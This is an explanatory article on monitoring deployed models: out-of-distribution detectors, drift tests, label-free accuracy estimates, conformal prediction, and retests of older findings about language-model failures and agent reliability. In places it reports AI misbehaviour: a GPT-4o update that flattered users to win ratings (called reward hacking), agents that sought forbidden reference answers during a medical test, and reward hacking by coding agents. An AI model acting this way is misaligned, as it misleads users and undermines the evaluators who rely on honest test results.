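Developers can't test a system on every input it will meet, so they also monitor it for problems while it runs. They may want to flag a single strange input, notice that a stream of inputs has drifted, or estimate how much accuracy the model has lost, and these tasks need different methods. At the fictional hospital, a photograph of a cat among the chest scans would be a strange input but not a drift. A winter epidemic would make the stream drift even though every scan looked ordinary. The hospital could detect both and still not know how many diagnoses were wrong.

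### Flagging a single input

A classifier computes a raw score f, called a logit, for each of its K classes. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest detector, which flags an input when the highest probability the network assigns to any class is low. That probability alone is misleading, since a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on images of pure noise. But its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so the detector still had an AUROC of 0.90. The detector did worse when the new data resembled the training data. With a program trained to label parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for blog posts,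 whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 4 and 4 give a top probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 6, −2 and −2. The energy score also reflects their overall size:

energy = −ln(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The energy is −12.0 in the first case and −6.0 in the second, and familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

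Other detectors use the network's features, which are the activations just before its last layer. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features z with the average features μ_c of each class c:

d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary within a class. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 3 in one feature adds 9 to the distance when that feature's variance is 1, but only 1 when its variance is 9. The detector flags an input that is far from every class.

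No method is best in every case. On three sets of images unlike anything in ImageNet, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.89 with energy scores, 0.85 with the highest class probability and 0.74 with Mahalanobis distance.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a much harder test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. They reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation photographs that an earlier project had failed to match to any of the 1,000 classes. They kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. The table shows how many of these 655 images each detector accepted when its threshold let through 95% of ordinary images. EVA02-L is a larger and more accurate network than ResNet-50.

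| Detector | ResNet-50: accepted | ResNet-50: AUROC | EVA02-L: accepted | EVA02-L: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 85.8% | 0.718 | 70.5% | 0.744 |
| Energy | 88.9% | 0.715 | 67.2% | 0.689 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0% | 0.615 | 66.7% | 0.833 |
| Mahalanobis++ (features first scaled to equal length) | 82.3% | 0.704 | 65.0% | 0.838 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 91.5% | 0.541 | 75.3% | 0.783 |

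The new test is unusually hard because people had already mistaken its images for ImageNet classes. Random guessing would accept 95% of these images, and the best of 168 combinations of network and detector still accepted 64.4%. On an older test made of plant photographs, EVA02-L with its best detector accepted only 1.2%, so a detector's score depends heavily on which outside images the researchers choose.

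Some developers fit their detectors on samples of outside data, which can make the results look better than they are. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a detector on half of an outside dataset and tested it on the other half. With ImageNet networks, the AUROC was 0.989, but it fell to 0.917 on an outside dataset the detector had not seen. With networks trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, while a formula that needs no outside data scored 0.808. The detector had learned a shortcut, recognising particular datasets instead of unfamiliar images in general.

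### Uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas cannot solve the problem. Probabilities and energy measure how unsure a classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature distances measure how unusual an input's features are. None of them directly measures whether the input came from a different source.

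Changed inputs can be hard to detect when familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and detectors based on logits separated these from images outside the training distribution with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detection can also fail when unfamiliar inputs produce ordinary features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

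They also examine several common remedies:

- **Ensembles.** Developers train several models and treat disagreement as a warning. With enough training data the models converge and stop disagreeing, although strange inputs still exist.
- **Training with outside examples.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a chosen set of outside images improved detection on most tests with new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose images had changed in style or quality.
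- **Modelling the inputs.** A generative model can estimate how probable an input is in the training data. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally improbable among familiar data, so the model gives both the same score. But 3 is 55 times as likely under the outside curve as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely.

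The replies to this objection accept much of it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls the objection complementary to its own finding that some poor results come from faulty tests. One benchmark had included a class from the training data among the images that were meant to fall outside it, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) finds that, of the uncertainty measures it compares, mutual information works best. Mutual information measures how much the models in an ensemble disagree. If two models both give cat and dog 50% each, their mutual information is zero. If one is certain of cat and the other of dog, the average prediction is still 50% each, but the mutual information is 0.69. The measure therefore avoids flagging a familiar image as changed when the models agree that it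 is ambiguous, but it misses a dog that every model confidently calls a cat.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a method that counts the training examples similar to each input and returns a wide range of probabilities when there are few. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outside data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.931, against 0.918 for the best alternatives tested. It measures similarity using the classifier's own features, so if the classifier gives a dog the same features as a cat, the dog will still appear to have many similar training examples. The paper does not claim to have solved this problem.

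Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that some networks do have the necessary features. They tested SigLIP2-g, which matches images to text, by comparing each image with the names of ImageNet's classes and with names of other things. The detector accepted 51.3% of the outside images when GPT-5.4 supplied the other names, but only 6.0% when the researchers supplied the correct ones. This supports Li and colleagues' point that a detector needs information about what lies outside the training data, which developers rarely have in advance.

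A weak detector can still be somewhat useful. In *MOOD* (2026), which tests predictions of material properties, the best family of detectors had an average AUROC of 0.553, but withholding the predictions it flagged removed large errors somewhat more often than withholding predictions at random.

### Noticing that a stream has drifted

A batch of inputs provides more evidence than a single one. A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

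Z = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

F(t) is the share of a batch with values up to t, and Z is the largest gap between the two batches' shares at any t. Suppose the hospital's model gives a pneumonia probability of 0.5 or less to 90% of old scans and 75% of new ones. If the gap is widest there, Z is 0.15. With 100 scans in each batch, the test raises an alarm only when Z is above about 0.19, a level that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time, so this gap does not trigger it. With 10,000 scans in each batch, the threshold is about 0.019, and the test easily detects the same gap.

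Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on raw pixels, on compressed versions of the images and on a classifier's outputs. They simulated shifts in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a class, for example. The best method overall ran a separate test on each of the classifier's ten output probabilities. It detected these shares of the shifts:

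| Size of shift | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 40%. Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. Repeating the tests also adds false alarms. If a hospital ran one corrected set of tests a week, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be up to 93%, assuming the weeks were independent. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these, but small drifts would take longer to detect.

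Large batches also reveal harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The shift had little effect on accuracy. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they trained a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. They then checked the original model's accuracy on the inputs that the second classifier most confidently identified as new. This check requires correct labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the inputs. The labeled inputs are the most unusual in the batch, so the model may do better on the rest.

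Tests on outputs can miss a shift. If patients with a new disease start arriving at the hospital and the model assigns them the same mix of probabilities as it did earlier patients, the outputs look unchanged.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy from a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 labelled cases from the old source. An engineer finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds in exactly 900 of those cases, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 in only 780 of 1,000 new cases, its estimated accuracy on them is 78%. In the paper's experiments, which included the WILDS datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method doesn't require calibrated probabilities,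 but it fails if the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

Another method compares models with one another. Accuracy on new data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on old data, as Miller and colleagues found, but drawing that line takes labels from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. If the line on the probit scale is

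new = 0.8 × old − 0.2

then a model with 95% accuracy on old data should have about 87% on new data. The paper does not claim that the pattern is universal, and it suggests checking that agreement really does follow a line. Networks that share a shortcut can agree on the same wrong answers, which can cause the overestimates mentioned earlier.

Neither method can work for every shift. Suppose the hospital's doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, and the model's accuracy on the same 1,000 scans drops from 90% to 87%. The scans, the model's confidence and its agreement with other models all stay the same. Any method that uses only this information gives the same accuracy estimate before and after the change, so it must be wrong at least once. The error could be far larger than 3 points, since reversing the right answer to every yes-or-no question would turn 90% accuracy into 10%.

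In the terms used earlier, p(y|x) has changed while p(x) has not. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore always requires an assumption about how the right answers relate to the inputs. Labelling a random sample of new cases avoids that assumption. If the true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 100 will usually estimate it to within about 8 percentage points.

### Sets of answers with a known success rate

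Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, called its coverage. Here is the calculation for 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, which are labelled cases that the model has not trained on:

1. For each calibration case, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
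2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new case, return every answer with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new scan a 55% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 10% of no disease and 5% of a tumour, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

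The method works because, if all 100 cases come from the same source, the new case's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces larger prediction sets.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples and new cases. With 99 calibration cases, a hospital's actual coverage is typically within about 3 points of 90%. Coverage can also vary between groups, since 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest still averages 90%.

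The symmetry requires **exchangeability**, meaning that the order of the cases does not affect their joint probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any distribution, but not when the distribution changes after calibration. Suppose 79 of the calibration scans are clear and 20 are grainy, and the 0.85 cut-off covers 78 of the clear ones and 12 of the grainy ones. If the new machines make half of all scans grainy, coverage falls to about 79%.

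Reweighting can repair this. Each calibration case gets a weight that reflects how much more common such inputs have become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Grainy scans have risen from about 20% to 50% of cases, so each gets a weight of 2.5. Clear scans have fallen from about 80% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.625. The cut-off now has to cover 90% of the total weight, including the new case's weight, instead of 90 of 100 cases. It rises until it covers at least 17 of the 20 grainy scans. This restores 90% coverage on average but makes the sets larger.

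The repair is exact only if the weights are right and p(y|x) has not changed. In practice, engineers estimate the weights, for example with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. If a new scan resembles nothing in the calibration data, its own weight dominates the total and the method returns every possible answer. If doctors change the definition of pneumonia, no weighting of the scans can restore the guarantee, and the hospital needs new labels.

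### Language models and agents

Detectors based on uncertainty have the same weakness with text as with images. Li and colleagues tested them on BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, both outside datasets, so they did hardly better than guessing. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may still answer many of its examples correctly. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, a task BART's three labels were not designed for. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, also detects uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity.

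A conformal guarantee can fail for a language model even when users' questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice. Both can change the scores that set the cut-off. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. A company that quantizes a model after calibrating it therefore needs to calibrate it again.

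*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* tests its method on an agent planning a drive across a small grid. The short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, while a longer route is safe. The agent learns the risks from a fixed set of recorded crossings. If the records contain no crash, the ordinary estimate of the risk is zero, and an agent that relies on it takes the short route, even if its objective is to avoid rare disasters. But a square with a 10% risk would produce five safe crossings in a row 59% of the time. The credal agent considers every level of risk that is reasonably compatible with the records, and it never crashed in the experiment.

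That agent planned its route in advance on a simple map. Conformal prediction is harder to apply to agents that use software tools, because a mistake at one step changes the inputs to the next, so the steps are not exchangeable. A developer could treat each complete task as one case, but the calculation above would require 99 completed tasks with known outcomes, and the guarantee would cover only tasks from the same source.

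## Do larger and newer models outgrow these failures?

Many well-known failures are less common in newer language models. When researchers repeated old experiments on recent models, most of the reported effects had shrunk or disappeared. However, some newer models fabricated more than the ones they replaced, and agents' accuracy has improved faster than their reliability.

### Fifty old findings on twenty newer models

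Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how long published claims about language models stay true. They chose 50 widely cited claims and repeated each experiment on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend across release dates and compared its end point with the original result:

relative effect = effect on the trend line in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

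A claim counts as expired if the relative effect is 0.2 or less. Suppose a paper reported that a model gave up 50% of its correct answers when a user challenged them. If the trend has since fallen to 8%, the relative effect is 0.16 (8 / 50), so the claim has expired.

| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
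| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing software packages, fabricating in specialist subjects, mishandling instructions spread over several messages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own text when grading, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

The clearest improvement is in invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in a post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, says the rate of invented references in leading models is at or approaching zero. But models still invent software packages and make things up in specialist subjects, though less than before.

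The expired claims lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature. This average underestimates how long a typical finding lasts because it leaves out the 28 claims that have not expired. Lifetimes varied widely. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after a paper described the problem, while their tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

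An expired claim can still be true of a particular model, because the verdict depends on the trend across all 20 models. The choice of claims may also exaggerate how often models outgrow their failures, since developers are more likely to fix a widely cited flaw than an obscure one.

Two of the three strengthened tendencies could mislead developers and users. A model that favours its own text is unreliable at comparing its answers with another model's. Training on users' approval may lead a model to praise whatever the user prefers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings, as Губайловский recounts in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The flattery was a form of reward hacking because it earned good ratings whether or not the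 advice was good.

Better models have not yet stopped the rise of invented references in published papers. An audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. This is consistent with the retest, because papers typically take 100 to 200 days to appear, so those from early 2026 reflect the models of 2025. Topaz also points out that many people use older models.

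### What the original prompts can show

Reusing the original prompts makes results easier to compare across models, but those prompts have been public for months or years. A newer model may have trained on them, on the papers that printed them or on online discussions of the answers. A model can learn that "strawberry" contains three Rs without getting any better at counting letters.

Models that can search the web can look up a test's answers even if they never trained on them. Jung (2026), in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes a test that compares the conclusions agents draw from medical research with published expert reviews. The agents looked for the reviews even though their instructions forbade it. Jung and colleagues keep adding questions from newly published reviews, which makes models less likely to have seen the answers in training.

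Leaked prompts are a bigger problem when a question has a single answer that a model can memorise, as a question about one word does. A literature review has no set answer, and the model must supply titles that exist, so memorised answers cannot easily explain the improvement in references. That improvement may still be smaller on topics that the original prompts did not cover.

The retest also cannot show whether the total number of failures has fallen, because all 50 claims describe the behaviour of earlier models. It can detect whether old failures have faded, but not whether new ones have appeared. For example, reward hacking by coding agents was hardly an issue for chatbots that could not run code.

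### Newer models that did worse

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. Larger models and those with more training to follow instructions gave more right answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions. They gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided, and people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. The models still failed on some easy questions, so users could not identify a level of difficulty at which they could safely rely on the models.

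OpenAI reported a similar pattern in April 2025 with PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures. Its o3 model fabricated about twice as often as the older o1, and the smaller o4-mini fabricated even more often. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the published percentages are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Fabricated | Neither | Right, out of those answered |
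|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI said o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. Out of 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It had more knowledge than o1 but guessed too often. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge, and said it needed more research to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

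Later results were mixed. In August 2025, OpenAI reported PersonQA fabrication rates of 49% for its open model gpt-oss-120b and 53% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The same document gave o4-mini a rate of 36%, not the 48% reported elsewhere, with its accuracy unchanged, so comparisons between PersonQA figures from different documents are unreliable. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and said it had reduced fake citations and other fabrications, according to Information for Practice's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*. The small version of GPT-5 also gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mainly because it abstained more often.

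The trend that Zhou and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable as models grow. Gemini 4 Argon's low fabrication rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that developers can reverse it by training models to abstain, and on HalluHard, larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family.

A newer version can also appear to do worse because of a faulty test. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* describes a 2023 study in which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few months apart and found improvements on some prompts and declines on others. In the most striking result, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number in that test was prime, so a model could get close to either score by giving the same answer every time. After critics pointed this out, a revised version of the study added non-prime numbers. On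 the revised test, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, still a large decline, but to the level of guessing instead of near zero.

### Accuracy without reliability

A model can score higher on average and still give erratic answers. Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business papers (The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*). Accuracy rose from 76.5% with ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 to 80% with GPT-5 mini in 2025. The share of hypotheses judged correctly all ten times rose from 66.3% to 72.9%.

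The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 mini recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. Even if it recognised every supported one, its accuracy could reach 80% only if about 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored at least that much. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, so its results are weak evidence about the best models.

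Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models, whose release dates span two years. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and combined three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, the score for results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.
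- **Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy. The alterations are faults in its tools, harmless changes in its environment (such as a new date format) and rewordings of the instructions. An agent that falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's confidence indicates when it will succeed. The score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

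Suppose one agent completes the same 80 of 100 tasks on every run, while another has an 80% chance of completing each task on any run. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check all of the second one's work.

The researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose, and they identified consistency and predictability as the areas that most need work. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, gives these results on two benchmarks:

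| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The formulas for these measures are not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them that way. If an agent's chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 50%, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score for that task falls from 0.64 to 0. Predictability has the opposite bias, because it can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and always states 79.5% confidence scores 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5 on the second benchmark, although its confidence never helps a user tell a success from a failure. Robustness was already near its maximum and had little room to rise. The scoring therefore partly explains the slow growth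 in overall reliability, but the low consistency on the first benchmark would still be a practical problem for anyone using the agent.

### Reading a clock

Skills also improve unevenly, so a model's ability at one task can be a poor guide to its ability at another. The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, reported that the best model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, although AI could already win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On ClockBench, a set of 180 clocks with varied faces, the best model in September 2025 had scored 13.3%, compared with 89.1% for people. The AI Index figure predates the current leading models, so it is better evidence of uneven progress than of current limits.

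### A better rule, wider coverage or a patch

A model can stop making a known mistake for three reasons. It may have learned a better general rule, its training may have covered more cases of the same kind, or its developers may have corrected its answers to the particular questions that exposed the problem. This last kind of fix can also happen by accident, if those questions leak into the training data. In the strawberry example, a model with a general rule can spell out any string and count its letters, one with wider coverage can handle most ordinary words, and a patched one answers correctly only for "strawberry".

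| Test | General rule | Wider coverage | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "strawberry" | Right | Right | Right |
| An ordinary word that the original papers never used | Right | Usually right | Unreliable |
| "brrtolarr", an invented string | Right | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The main limit of retesting a model with the original prompts is that a correct answer could come from a narrow patch, long practice with similar problems or a general rule. New questions of the same kind can rule out a narrow patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, still solved nearly all school arithmetic problems with new names and numbers, so it had not merely memorised the published answers. But the problems kept their structure, so the result fits either of the other two explanations.

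Unfamiliar versions of a task better distinguish between those two explanations. For clocks, researchers could explain a change to the dial, such as mirroring it or dividing it into 10 hours instead of 12, and compare the results with those on ordinary dials. A model that works out the time from the hands' angles should adapt, while one that matches familiar pictures should do much worse. Models often failed a similar follow-up to the car-wash question, about having new tyres fitted.

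The tests also need cases in which the old mistake would be the right answer. A patch can replace one shortcut with its opposite, as when a prompt meant to correct GPT-5.4's car-wash errors led it to infer requirements that did not exist. The prime-number test could not detect this kind of swap until it included numbers that were not prime.

A paper about a failure cannot have caused an improvement that began in models trained before the paper appeared. The tendency to overcomplicate arithmetic faded within about six weeks of the paper that described it. That left little time for several developers to read the paper, retrain their models and release them, so the improvement was probably already under way.

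Developers can get more direct evidence by searching the training data for the test questions. If they find any, they can train a second copy of the model without them and check whether the improvement remains. They can then repeat the test with similar questions removed as well. If the improvement disappears only at that second step, it came from wider coverage in the training data. Retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders can do it only when the developer publishes the training data, as OLMo's developer does.
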